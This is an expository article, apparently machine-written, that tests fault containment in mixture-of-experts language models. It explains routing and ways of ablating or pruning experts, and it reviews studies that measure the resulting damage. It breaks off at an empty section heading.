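# Expert ablation and pruning as a test of fault containment in mixture-of-experts models

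## What is an expert, and what would a contained failure look like?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many small parallel networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on any given input. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues on adaptive mixtures of local experts. Developers use this design because adding experts gives a model more parameters, the learned numbers it stores, without a matching increase in computation, which depends on how many experts run. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 47 billion parameters that uses 13 billion of them on each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit.

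From the outside, a mixture-of-experts model looks like an office with departments, so one might hope that if one expert goes wrong, only the work it handles will suffer. Software engineers split large programs into separate services partly to contain failures in this way, and Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI also take the form of many separate services. Whether experts contain failures too depends on how they connect to the rest of the model.

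### How a layer with experts works

Mixtral and its successors are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (in Mixtral, a list of 4,096 numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the token's residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

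Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens by reading from the streams of earlier tokens and writing into the stream of the current one. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, the feed-forward part is a single network that every token passes through. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with several, each with its own weights, and adds a router that selects which of them each token uses.

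The router is small. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the usual form in open-weight models is one linear projection, which means that the layer multiplies the token's vector x by a single matrix and gets one score per expert. The layer keeps the k highest scores and discards the others (top-k routing). A softmax function turns the surviving scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output of the layer is the weighted sum

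y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. The weight is zero for every expert outside the top k, so the computer never has to run those experts at all.

Take a toy layer with four experts and k = 2. Suppose the router's scores for some token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The first two experts survive, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is 0.73·E₁(x) + 0.27·E₂(x). The model adds this vector to the token's residual stream, and the next layer starts from the new total. (Some details vary. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, write the softmax over all the experts first and pick the top k afterwards, in which case the chosen weights add up to less than one.)

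Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) gives the output of such a layer as the weighted sum above plus the unweighted outputs of the shared experts. DeepSeek's models have shared experts, but Mixtral and the Qwen3 models do not. This difference matters for faults because a broken shared expert affects every token.

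An expert belongs to one layer only, so expert 5 of the first layer and expert 5 of the second are different networks. Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each, 256 experts in all, and one set of attention weights that serves every token. It is not eight complete models of seven billion parameters each, as its name suggests. Later designs divide the feed-forward part into many more, smaller experts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 48 layers of 128 experts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that appears in many of the removal experiments. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) gives the totals for that model and for the smaller research model OLMoE. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Kimi announced in July 2026, goes furthest, with 896 experts per layer. Its model card counts 93 layers, one of them dense.

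| Model | Layers with experts | Experts per layer | Experts chosen per token in each layer | Experts in all | Share of experts that one token uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 | 25% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 | 6.25% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 896 | 16 | 82,432 | 1.8% |

Each token passes through 384 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, eight in each of 48 layers. Removing one expert changes at most one of the eight expert outputs summed in a single layer.

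Developers don't assign experts subjects such as chemistry or French, though the word "expert" may suggest that they do. They train the router and the experts together on the same text, usually with a load-balancing penalty that pushes the router to use all the experts about equally. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that it is still controversial whether experts come to specialise by subject anyway.

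### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build reliable computers have a settled vocabulary for things going wrong, and it fits neural networks better than one might expect. The usual reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

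In a mixture-of-experts model, the fault might be an expert whose weights a researcher has deleted. The error is then the change this causes in the residual stream, and the failure, if one occurs, is a wrong answer in the model's output.

A fault may not cause an error, and an error may not cause a failure. A fault is dormant until something activates it, and a missing expert has no effect on a token that the router would have sent elsewhere. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a given expert handles one token in sixteen on average, so the fault is dormant for most tokens but will almost certainly be activated somewhere in a page of text. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an error may not become a failure if the system contains redundancy, or if the faulty part of its state is never used or is overwritten in time. They add that redundancy can be unintentional and that a system without any is nearly impossible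 to build.

Both routes exist in a transformer. Seven other experts contribute to the same sum, and some of them may supply much of what the missing one would have supplied. Overwriting is possible as well: Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear out what earlier layers wrote, by reading a piece of the stream and adding its negative. Otherwise, whatever a layer writes stays in the stream to the end. (Kimi K3 departs from the standard here, as its layers retrieve earlier outputs selectively and do not accumulate them all uniformly.)

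The terms "fault" and "failure" also apply at each level of a system, so a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. If an expert returns the wrong vector, the expert has failed and its layer has a fault, but the model as a whole may or may not fail. Most disputes about how robust these models are concern how often such faults make the whole model fail, and on which tasks.

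### Faults that announce themselves

A system can tolerate a part that stops more easily than one that keeps running incorrectly. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) defined the ideal case as a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects of that failure become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider) also specified that other processors can detect the halt, which lets the rest of the system send work elsewhere.

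The opposite case is a silent fault, in which a part keeps returning wrong output without any warning. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled failure" and use "silent failure" for a part that delivers nothing at all.) Programmers guard against silent faults by making modules check their data. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985), written from inside the computer maker Tandem, describes fault-tolerant systems in which a software module checked its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and signalled a failure and stopped if anything looked wrong.

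An expert has no such checks. It turns any input vector into an output vector, and the weighted sum has no way to mark an expert as unavailable. The layer adds even an all-zero output like any other vector. For the model to route around a stopped expert, the software running the model has to detect the stop and exclude that expert from selection. Removing an expert in an experiment therefore imitates a stop, and how closely it resembles a true fail-stop fault depends on whether the router is kept from selecting the removed expert. Damaged weights that still produce plausible vectors cause a silent fault instead.

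### Containment is not the same as masking

If a company runs payroll, email and invoicing as separate services and the payroll service crashes, nobody gets paid, but email still arrives and invoices still go out. The fault is contained because the harm stays within the function that the faulty part was there to perform. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a partial failure, because the system has lost some of its services but still offers others.

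Now suppose that two disks each hold a full copy of the payroll records, and one disk fails. Friday's wages still go out on time, and no user notices anything. This is fault masking, in which a fault has no visible effect because another part makes up for it.

Gray shows that redundancy and modularity work differently and strengthen each other. John von Neumann had calculated that a machine made of unreliable parts would need 20,000-fold redundancy to run for a century between failures. By 1985, engineers achieved very high availability with twofold redundancy. Gray attributed the difference to modularity. Von Neumann's design lacked it, so a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine, whereas in a modern machine a failure within a module affected only that module.

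His disk example also shows the danger in masking, which is that it hides the loss of the redundancy it depends on. A single disk of the time ran for over 10,000 hours between failures. A mirrored pair would run for more than a thousand years if someone replaced a dead disk within a day. If nobody noticed the first failure, the pair would last 15,000 hours on average, or less than two years, assuming 10,000 hours per disk and a constant failure rate. Avižienis and colleagues give the same warning about masking in general.

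Suppose a researcher removes one expert, runs the model on ten tests, and finds every score unchanged. This result doesn't establish that the fault was contained. A contained fault should damage the function that the broken part served and leave everything else intact, and ten unchanged scores are evidence only for the second half of that. The scores would be the same if the fault were masked, if the router sent none of the test tokens to the missing expert, or if the tests left out the one thing that expert was good for. In any of these cases, we can't tell where the harm would have stopped had there been any.

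So a test of containment needs a fault large enough to hurt and independent evidence of what the broken part was for. The payroll service had a written specification before it ever crashed, but an expert has none. If a researcher defines an expert's function as whatever gets worse when the expert is gone, every fault counts as contained, including one that ruins the whole model. The researcher has to infer the function from other evidence, such as a record of which texts the router sends to that expert, and then remove the expert to test a prediction made in advance.

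### What kind of boundary an expert has

Each expert has its own weights and processes a token without using the outputs of the other experts in its layer. It runs only on the tokens that the router sends to it. From these facts alone, one could reasonably expect a fault in one expert to harm a limited set of inputs.

The boundary around an expert lacks the feature that Gray regarded as the source of containment in software, which is that processes share no state and communicate only through messages. Experts share state by design, because all their output goes into the residual stream, which every later layer reads. Later routers read it too, so an error in layer 3 can change which experts a token is routed to in layer 20. Attention can also spread the error from one token to later ones, including tokens that were never routed to the broken expert.

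Those reasons to expect faults to spread are not conclusive, because a sum of hundreds of small contributions may also absorb the loss of one without any trace. Given the model's structure, a failed expert could cause no visible damage, damage one kind of task, or damage everything. Only removing, pruning and corrupting experts can establish which of these happens, and for which experts. Such experiments test whether the boundary around an expert limits damage in the way that engineers intend the boundary around a separate service to limit it.

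## How is an expert disabled, and how is the damage measured?

Suppose a layer has four experts, the router gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for some token, and the model uses the top two. For simplicity, let each expert's output be a single number instead of a vector, with 2 from expert 1, 1 from expert 2 and 1.2 from expert 3. The intact layer adds 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 to the residual stream. If a researcher disables expert 1, the layer may add 0.3, 0.48, 0.96 or something else, because researchers use "disable" for several operations, which imitate different real faults.

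### Ways to take an expert out

Zeroing sets the expert's output to zero and changes nothing else. The router still picks expert 1, but its weight of 0.5 now multiplies zero, so the layer adds 0.3. This resembles an undetected failure in a real system, such as a service that returns empty replies while other programs keep sending it requests. Su and colleagues use "dynamic pruning" to mean skipping an expert whenever the router selects it, which amounts to zeroing.

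Excluding an expert at the router prevents it from being selected, so expert 3 takes its place. If experts 2 and 3 keep their original router weights, the layer adds 0.3 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.48. If the router recomputes its weights over the three remaining experts, 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.15 becomes 0.3, and the layer adds 0.96. Exclusion imitates a fail-stop fault that the serving software has detected, with a backup taking over. However, the backup is just the expert that the router ranked next for that token, not a copy of the lost one.

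A third option is to replace the expert's output with a constant. Zero is itself a constant, but an arbitrary one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model component. If expert 1 returns something close to 2 for almost every token, the later layers were trained with that offset present, so zeroing the expert removes the offset as well as any information about the token. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that because all components share the residual stream, zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later components inputs unlike any in training.

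Researchers therefore often replace the component's output with its average output (mean ablation) or its output on some other input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classifies both methods, along with zeroing, as total ablation, and adding random noise as partial ablation. Optimal ablation replaces the output with the constant that keeps the model's loss lowest.

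*MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) turns mean ablation into a pruning method. It replaces an expert with a "novice", a fixed vector equal to the expert's average output over the tokens in sample text that the router sent to it. The router still chooses the missing expert, and the layer adds the novice multiplied by the usual weight. If expert 1's average output were 1.8, the layer in the example would produce 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.3 = 1.2, close to the intact 1.3.

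The method replaces some experts with constants, choosing those whose output a constant should imitate best. It ranks experts by the average weight they receive when selected, multiplied by a measure of how much their output varies, and replaces the lowest-ranked. With a quarter of the experts replaced, the average score of Qwen2-57B-A14B on nine tests fell only from 71.89 to 71.75, while that of the much smaller OLMoE fell from 66.63 to 61.04. The nearest equivalent among software services is a program that uses a stored default answer when another service doesn't respond.

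Permanent pruning deletes the expert from the model's files. For any given token, the usual form has the same effect as exclusion with recomputed weights. But developers prune to save memory, so they remove many experts at once and choose the ones whose loss should do the least harm, whereas real faults are not selected this way.

Some developers also train the pruned model further, which can repair most of the damage. Zhang and colleagues compared MoNE with an older method that removes the experts with low router scores without replacing them. On OLMoE, the older method averaged 50.07, eleven points below MoNE. After both pruned models were trained on another two billion tokens, they scored 64.09 and 64.18. A model that loses an expert while running cannot be retrained first, so only scores from before the extra training are evidence about containment.

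### Why the remaining weights matter

In the example, exclusion leaves the same two experts running but gives 0.48 or 0.96, depending on their weights. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice on real models in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*.

The rule a model used in training determines whether the chosen weights add up to one. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2 use the router's raw probabilities, which total 0.8 in the example. Qwen3 and Granite, a family of models from IBM, divide the chosen weights by their sum, so the intact layer in the example would use weights of 0.625 and 0.375 and add 1.625.

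The experiment disabled the half of each layer's experts that had the lowest activation on ordinary web text. It tested four ways of disabling these same experts in each model. The table gives the resulting perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for four of the five models.

| Model (training rule) | Intact | Zeroing | Zeroing, survivors scaled up to sum to one | Exclusion, weights recomputed by the model's own rule | Exclusion, original raw probabilities |
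| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE (raw) | 10.89 | 798.58 | 16,072.70 | 232.77 | 352.42 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (raw) | 9.00 | 17.21 | 258,621.64 | 45.20 | 16.64 |
| Granite-3.1-3B (sum to one) | 7.89 | 112.63 | 73.98 | 44.26 | 10,301.60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (sum to one) | 8.01 | 11.23 | 11.54 | 10.90 | 111.84 |

The worst result always comes from the intervention that breaks the weighting rule the model was trained with. Models trained on raw probabilities collapse when the surviving experts' weights are scaled up to sum to one, and models trained on weights that sum to one do worst with raw probabilities. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, scaling up the weights raised perplexity from 17 to more than 258,000 with the same experts disabled.

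The formula in the paper explains why the effect is so large. Scaling up multiplies the surviving contributions by 1/(m − d), where m is the total weight of the experts the router chose and d is the part of that weight that belonged to disabled experts. For a token that used no disabled expert, d is zero, but the factor is still 1/m, or 1.25 in the example. The intervention therefore makes the experts' output too large relative to the rest of the residual stream for every token in every layer.

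A second experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows the same effect with no expert disabled. They set OLMoE to run 16 experts per token instead of eight. Perplexity was 10.75 under OLMoE's own weighting rule and 88.76 with the weights scaled to sum to one. With four experts per token, the figures were 15.28 and 27,852.

Nearly all of the damage behind the figure of 258,621 came from a change in arithmetic that every token shares, so the figure alone does not show that losing experts destroys the whole model.

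Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, split the error from pruning an expert into the effect of substituting another expert and the effect of rescaling the survivors. They argue that substitution matters more, because rescaling changes the size of the survivors' contributions but not their direction. Their derivation assumes weights that sum to one, and for models with such weights the table mostly supports them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three interventions that follow the training rule all give results between 10.90 and 11.54. The argument fails for models trained on raw probabilities, where a change in size alone can ruin the output.

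A replacement expert doesn't always help, even when the intervention follows the training rule. In OLMoE, both forms of exclusion did better than zeroing. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, zeroing did much better than exclusion with recomputed weights and about as well as exclusion with the original probabilities. A result about a disabled expert is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say both how they disabled it and how they weighted the remaining experts.

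### Measuring the damage

The most fine-grained measure is the change in loss at a single token. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If disabling an expert lowers p from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss rises by log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) defines an expert's importance at a token as the rise in loss when that expert is zeroed.

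They also measure how far the residual stream moves, as the length of the difference between the layer's output with and without the expert. In the example, zeroing moves the stream by 1.0, and exclusion with recomputed weights moves it by 0.34. For zeroing, the displacement in that layer is the expert's weight times the length of its output. Lasby and colleagues prune the experts with the lowest average of this product over the tokens that use them.

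In terms of faults, errors and failures, displacement measures the error, and the change in loss measures its effect on the model's output. A large displacement with no change in loss suggests that later layers masked the fault, but it could also mean that the ablation code is broken. Engmann and colleagues therefore check that disabling an expert has a larger effect at tokens that use it than at tokens that don't, and that switching the ablation off restores the original loss.

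Perplexity summarises the loss over a whole text as e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 9 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Averaging can hide rare but severe harm. If disabling an expert raises the loss by 2 nats on one token in a hundred and leaves the rest unchanged, perplexity rises only from 9.00 to 9.18. The median token loss would also hide this harm, but the 95th or 99th percentile can expose damage to a minority of tokens.

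Task accuracy is closer to what users notice, but it depends heavily on the kind of test. In most multiple-choice tests, the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the given options, and the model never has to write anything. Lasby and colleagues warn that neither these scores nor perplexity need be good proxies for the quality of text that a model writes itself. DeepSeek-V2-Lite with half its experts zeroed shows how far the measures can diverge:

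| Measure | Intact | Half the experts zeroed | Score from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 9.00 | 17.21 | |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to, two options) | 71.7% | 69.1% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects, four options) | 58.5% | 25.0% | 25% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems, written answers) | 66.2% | 0.4% | about 0% |

This fault might look masked on WinoGrande alone but fatal on GSM8K alone. Accuracy also stops distinguishing degrees of damage once it falls to chance. Under three of the interventions, OLMoE scored between 24.0% and 26.4% on MMLU, though its perplexity ranged from 233 to 16,073.

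Ablation can raise a test score without making the model better at the task. Zhou and colleagues zeroed the individual neurons within experts that contributed most on medical text. Qwen1.5-MoE's score on PubMedQA, a medical test with the answers yes, no and maybe, rose from 14.6% to 46.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the damaged one answered mostly yes or no. Always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%. The ablation had changed which answers the model tended to give, and the researchers left the result out of their comparison.

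### Controls

Disabling any expert is likely to have some effect, so researchers usually compare the damage with that from disabling the same number of experts at random. Su and colleagues ran two versions of this control and averaged each over five runs. One drew experts from the whole model, and the other drew them from the same layers as the experts under study. The second version matters because an error in an early layer passes through many later ones, so an early expert might look special only because of its position.

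One random draw of experts is not enough to measure the damage. When Cheng and colleagues excluded a random quarter of the experts in Granite-3.1-3B, three draws gave perplexities of 20.76, 24.82 and 745.75, against 7.89 for the intact model. The third draw alone would give a very misleading idea of what losing a quarter of the experts ordinarily does.

Comparing the chosen experts with random ones also can't show whether the chosen experts serve one function or all of them. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) adds a control for this. The study disables experts that seem to hold the answer to a particular question and checks whether the model can still answer it. It then repeats the test with experts picked for a different question. If the method tended to find experts that every question needs, disabling these mismatched experts would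 do far more harm than disabling random ones. It was only 2 to 3 percent more disruptive, which suggests that the method rarely picked such experts.

### A damage table

Researchers can present such results in a damage table, with one row per disabled expert and one column per task. Each entry is the number of percentage points the model loses on that task when that expert is disabled. The numbers in this example are invented.

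| Expert disabled | Mathematics | Code | Medicine | French | Sum | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: masked fault | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| B: contained fault | 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 26 | 0.92 |
| C: spreading fault | 22 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 90 | 0.28 |

The last column shows how concentrated the damage is. It is the largest loss in the row divided by the sum of all the losses, with any gain counted as zero. It equals 1 if all the damage falls on one task, and one divided by the number of tasks (0.25 here) if every task is damaged equally.

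The index is meaningless when the losses are small. Expert A scores 0.60, but a loss of 0.3 points is well within chance variation, because the standard error is about two points on a test of 500 questions that a model answers with 70% accuracy. Researchers should establish that there is damage before measuring how concentrated it is.

The index also depends on which columns the table includes. If the table listed algebra and geometry separately and disabling expert B lowered each score by 24 points, its index would drop from 0.92 to 0.48 without any change in the model. If mathematics were the only column, every expert whose removal lowered the score would have an index of 1.

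Points lost are not comparable across tests, either. Cheng and colleagues ran eight tests on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with half its experts zeroed, and the index across those tests is 0.42. That is more than three times the value for evenly spread damage, because the GSM8K score alone fell by 65.8 points. But the intact model scored only 33.5 points above guessing on MMLU, and it lost that whole margin. Dividing each loss by the intact model's margin over guessing on that test shows that the two collapses were equally complete.

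The index also does not depend on what the expert was for. If the router sent expert B mostly French text, a loss confined to mathematics would still score 0.92, even though the expert did not appear to serve mathematics. A high index counts as containment only if the damage falls in the column that the researchers predicted.

### Unrelated tasks and double dissociation

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model's ability in a subject depends on particular parts of the model. In six models, they zeroed the 10% of the experts' neurons that contributed most on code. All six then scored zero on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 15.86 points across nine tasks, so the number of missing neurons can't explain the drop to zero.

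The code scores of zero are strong evidence that writing code requires those neurons. They don't show containment, because the researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the subject they had removed. A model would score zero on code whether it had lost only its ability to program or could no longer produce a sentence. Containment mostly means that other abilities still work, which only scores on unrelated tasks can show.

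Those tasks should cover unrelated subjects in a similar format. Zhou and colleagues found that, within the same subject or language, the most important neurons for written answers and for multiple-choice questions overlapped by 35% on average, while those for two samples in the same format overlapped by more than 60%. If a table compares written mathematics with multiple-choice history, a difference between the columns may come from the format.

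Differences in task difficulty cause a similar problem. Zeroing the chosen experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered the mathematics score by 66 points and the pronoun score by less than three. These scores are consistent with two explanations. The experts may have handled mathematics, which is rare in the web text that the researchers used to choose them. Or written chains of reasoning may fail first under any damage, because one mistake spoils the answer.

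Neuropsychologists face the same ambiguity when a brain injury harms one ability and spares another. They resolve it by looking for a second injury with the opposite pattern, which gives what Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955 called a double dissociation. Suppose that losing expert B lowers a model's mathematics score by 24 points and its French score by one, while losing another expert, D, lowers mathematics by one point and French by 20. If mathematics were simply more fragile, losing D should have lowered the mathematics score by at least 20 points. General fragility therefore can't explain both results, and the two tasks must depend on the two experts to different degrees.

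The comparison is only fair if the researchers disable both experts in the same way. They also have to choose the pair using one set of questions and test it on another, because a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B has thousands of experts, and a search through their noisy results will turn up some pairs with opposite patterns by luck.

Even a genuine double dissociation provides no evidence about the experts that the researchers left out. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), which disables experts to imitate language disorders, first disabled them one at a time. It found 551 whose loss lowered scores on tests of meaning and 1,020 whose loss lowered scores on a test of grammar. Some of the experts whose loss did the most damage were on both lists. The researchers excluded these from the later experiments, in which they disabled experts in batches, so that each simulated disorder would stay specific.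 That was reasonable for modelling a particular disorder, but it meant that the later experiments did not test the faults most likely to spread.

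## What happens when one ordinary expert is removed?

Removing one ordinary expert usually has very little effect. In a test described in *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026), researchers barred OLMoE's router from choosing expert 9 in layer 1. (Numbering starts at 0, so layer 1 is the second of OLMoE's 16 layers.) They chose this expert because a search for unusually important experts had flagged it. The model averaged 66.71 on nine tasks, against 66.88 when they barred another expert in the same layer. The confidence interval for the difference, −0.57 to +0.24 points, includes zero. However, the same operation on one expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered the score by 5.17 points.

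Such a small loss could mean that other parts made up for the missing expert, or that the model never needed it much.

### Damaging every expert in turn

*Bridging Brains and Models* ran its single-expert tests on the instruction-tuned version of OLMoE, which has 1,024 experts in all. The researchers overwrote one expert's weights with random numbers instead of removing the expert, ran the tests, and restored the weights before moving on to the next. The router could still choose the damaged expert, which then added noise to the residual stream. This is a silent fault, and it may well do more harm than zeroing, especially in early layers, where an intact expert adds very little.

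The study counts the loss of an expert as harmful if it lowers the score at all, which gives 551 harmful losses for meaning and 1,020 for grammar. If removing an expert moved scores up or down at random, about 512 losses would lower each score, so 551 is only slightly more than chance would produce. Chance can't explain 1,020, but a baseline score that was slightly too high for some technical reason could. A sham lesion, which overwrites an expert with its own weights, would test for this error.

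Damaging a single expert lowered both scores in at least 547 of 551 cases, and only four experts failed to lower the grammar score. The largest drops on both measures came from damaging expert 57 in layer 0, which cut the correlation between the model's judgements of meaning and human ones from 0.569 to 0.447, and grammar accuracy from 75.4% to 71.8%. The model lost 21% of its margin over guessing on meaning and 14% on grammar. The drops shrank quickly after that. The second-largest drop in the meaning correlation was 0.033, and the fifteenth-largest was 0.005.

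Four experts were among the worst fifteen on both lists: expert 57 in layer 0, expert 30 in layer 2, expert 59 in layer 12 and expert 2 in layer 13. Two unrelated lists of fifteen from 1,024 experts would share 0.2 on average. In this model, the experts that mattered most for meaning also tended to matter for grammar. These four may have had a general function, or the router may have sent them more tokens, which would spread their noise more widely.

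### Removing an expert tied to one subject

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, studied experts that seemed to specialize in a subject. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they identified the expert that the router most often ranked first for religious words. They then raised these experts' router scores in 16 middle layers while the model continued neutral English sentences. This made religious words about seven times as likely as raising random experts' scores did, even though they had identified the religious experts using Chinese words.

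Promoting these experts can push the model towards religion. To test whether the model needs them, Athmaram and colleagues removed one of them at a single layer, on prompts where the router had chosen it, and compared this with removing a similar expert that had no link to religion. Relative to the comparison, removing the religion expert changed the probability of religious words by −0.26 percentage points, with an interval from −0.62 to +0.04. When the comparison expert also had outputs of similar size, the gap was 0.09 points. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert. However, the promotion covered 16 layers and the removal only one, so the two experiments are not evenly matched.

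This result is less surprising given how subject knowledge is spread across experts. Zhou and colleagues searched the same model for neurons that rank among the most important for only one of nine kinds of text. For any one kind, about 16% of a layer's experts (21 of 128) hold more than their share of these neurons, and together they hold 83%. An average expert in this group therefore holds about 4% of these neurons in its layer, and the model has 48 layers. Most of these experts also serve other subjects.

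A different router can produce a different result. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests a model whose router picks experts by geometric similarity. Blocking a single expert associated with time lowered the measured probability on matching prompts by 33.7%, and blocking one associated with geography lowered it by 23.2%. Blocking up to 99 neighbouring experts along with the time expert made no further difference. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but that is a weak control. One layer has more than a thousand experts, so the router probably never chose the random one for those prompts. For two other categories, blocking the matching expert made almost no difference because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts.

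### Can usage statistics identify the experts that matter?

Developers who prune models often assume that an expert's behaviour on ordinary text shows how much the model needs it. Engmann and colleagues tested this assumption in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite using four statistics: how often the router picks an expert, the expert's average router weight when picked, the size of its activations, and how much they vary. They tested each statistic at five layers of each model, for a total of 60 combinations, or cells.

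For each cell, they sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position they ranked the experts in use by the statistic, then recorded the rise in loss from zeroing the top-ranked expert and, separately, the bottom-ranked one. If the statistic is a good guide, zeroing the top-ranked expert should raise the loss more.

The researchers expressed the result as Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The largest value in the 60 cells was 0.222. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that the top-ranked expert mattered more at 58% of positions, compared with 50% by chance. Since some of 60 cells will look significant by luck, they required a p-value below 0.0025 on a t-test and agreement from a rank-based test that outliers affect less, and no cell met both requirements.

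The statistics may still carry some information, since the uncertainty in each cell is about 0.14 in either direction and small effects could go undetected. Activation size had a positive effect in 14 of its 15 cells, averaging 0.065, whereas a useless statistic should come out negative about half the time. That may be a weak signal, but it would be far too weak to pick out the expert that matters at a given token.

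To check that their method could detect an effect, Engmann and colleagues repeated it with the router's weight for each expert at that token. One of 15 cells, the last layer of OLMoE, gave a significant result, with a d of 0.231 and a p-value of 0.0013. But its p-value on the rank-based test was 0.019, above the limit of 0.01 for this set of cells. The researchers had dismissed a nearly identical result in Qwen1.5-MoE (a d of 0.222, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.036) because it failed the rank-based test. The OLMoE result fails by the same rule, so the check is weaker evidence than the paper suggests that the method would have detected a useful statistic.

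The choice of layers also matters. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite they tested layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26, so they did not test the expert in layer 3 whose removal lowered the model's score by 5.17 points.

### Removing most of a token's experts

In a further experiment on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues zeroed more and more of the eight experts a token used in one layer, starting with the one with the highest weight. They tested six layers. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, with 500 token positions for each entry.

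| Experts zeroed | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 8 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

At the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of eight experts added at most 0.083 nats to the loss, lowering the probability of the correct next token by about 8%. Removing only two experts at layer 15 increased the loss more.

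The average at layer 15 is misleading, because the loss barely rose for most tokens. With seven experts gone, the median rise was below 0.02 nats, but the 95th percentile was 2.633. For one token in twenty, the probability of the correct token fell to a fourteenth of its original value or less, for example from 50% to under 4%. The earlier layers had a milder version of the same pattern, where the 95th percentile reached 0.709 nats, enough to halve the probability. The damage falls on a minority of tokens, but the researchers did not sort those tokens by subject, so this is not yet evidence of containment.

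Most tokens may hardly need that layer's experts, since the residual stream still carries everything the other layers write. This explanation is at least as likely as the one remaining expert doing the work of the other seven. Zeroing one expert moves the stream by 0.004 on average at layer 0 and by 0.170 at layer 15. Layer 15 is also the last, so no later layer can correct an error made there. The size of the displacement alone doesn't explain why the effects are concentrated in the last layer, because the displacement grows about as much with depth in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the researchers found no similar concentration.

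The test is also much milder than a permanent loss, because it removes experts at only one position in one layer, whereas a broken expert would be missing for every token that needed it. OLMoE can do without nearly all its experts in one place, but not everywhere at once. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, limited OLMoE to a single expert per token on questions of fact, the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions only 15% to 19% of the time, compared with 83% normally.

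### Do late layers tolerate more damage?

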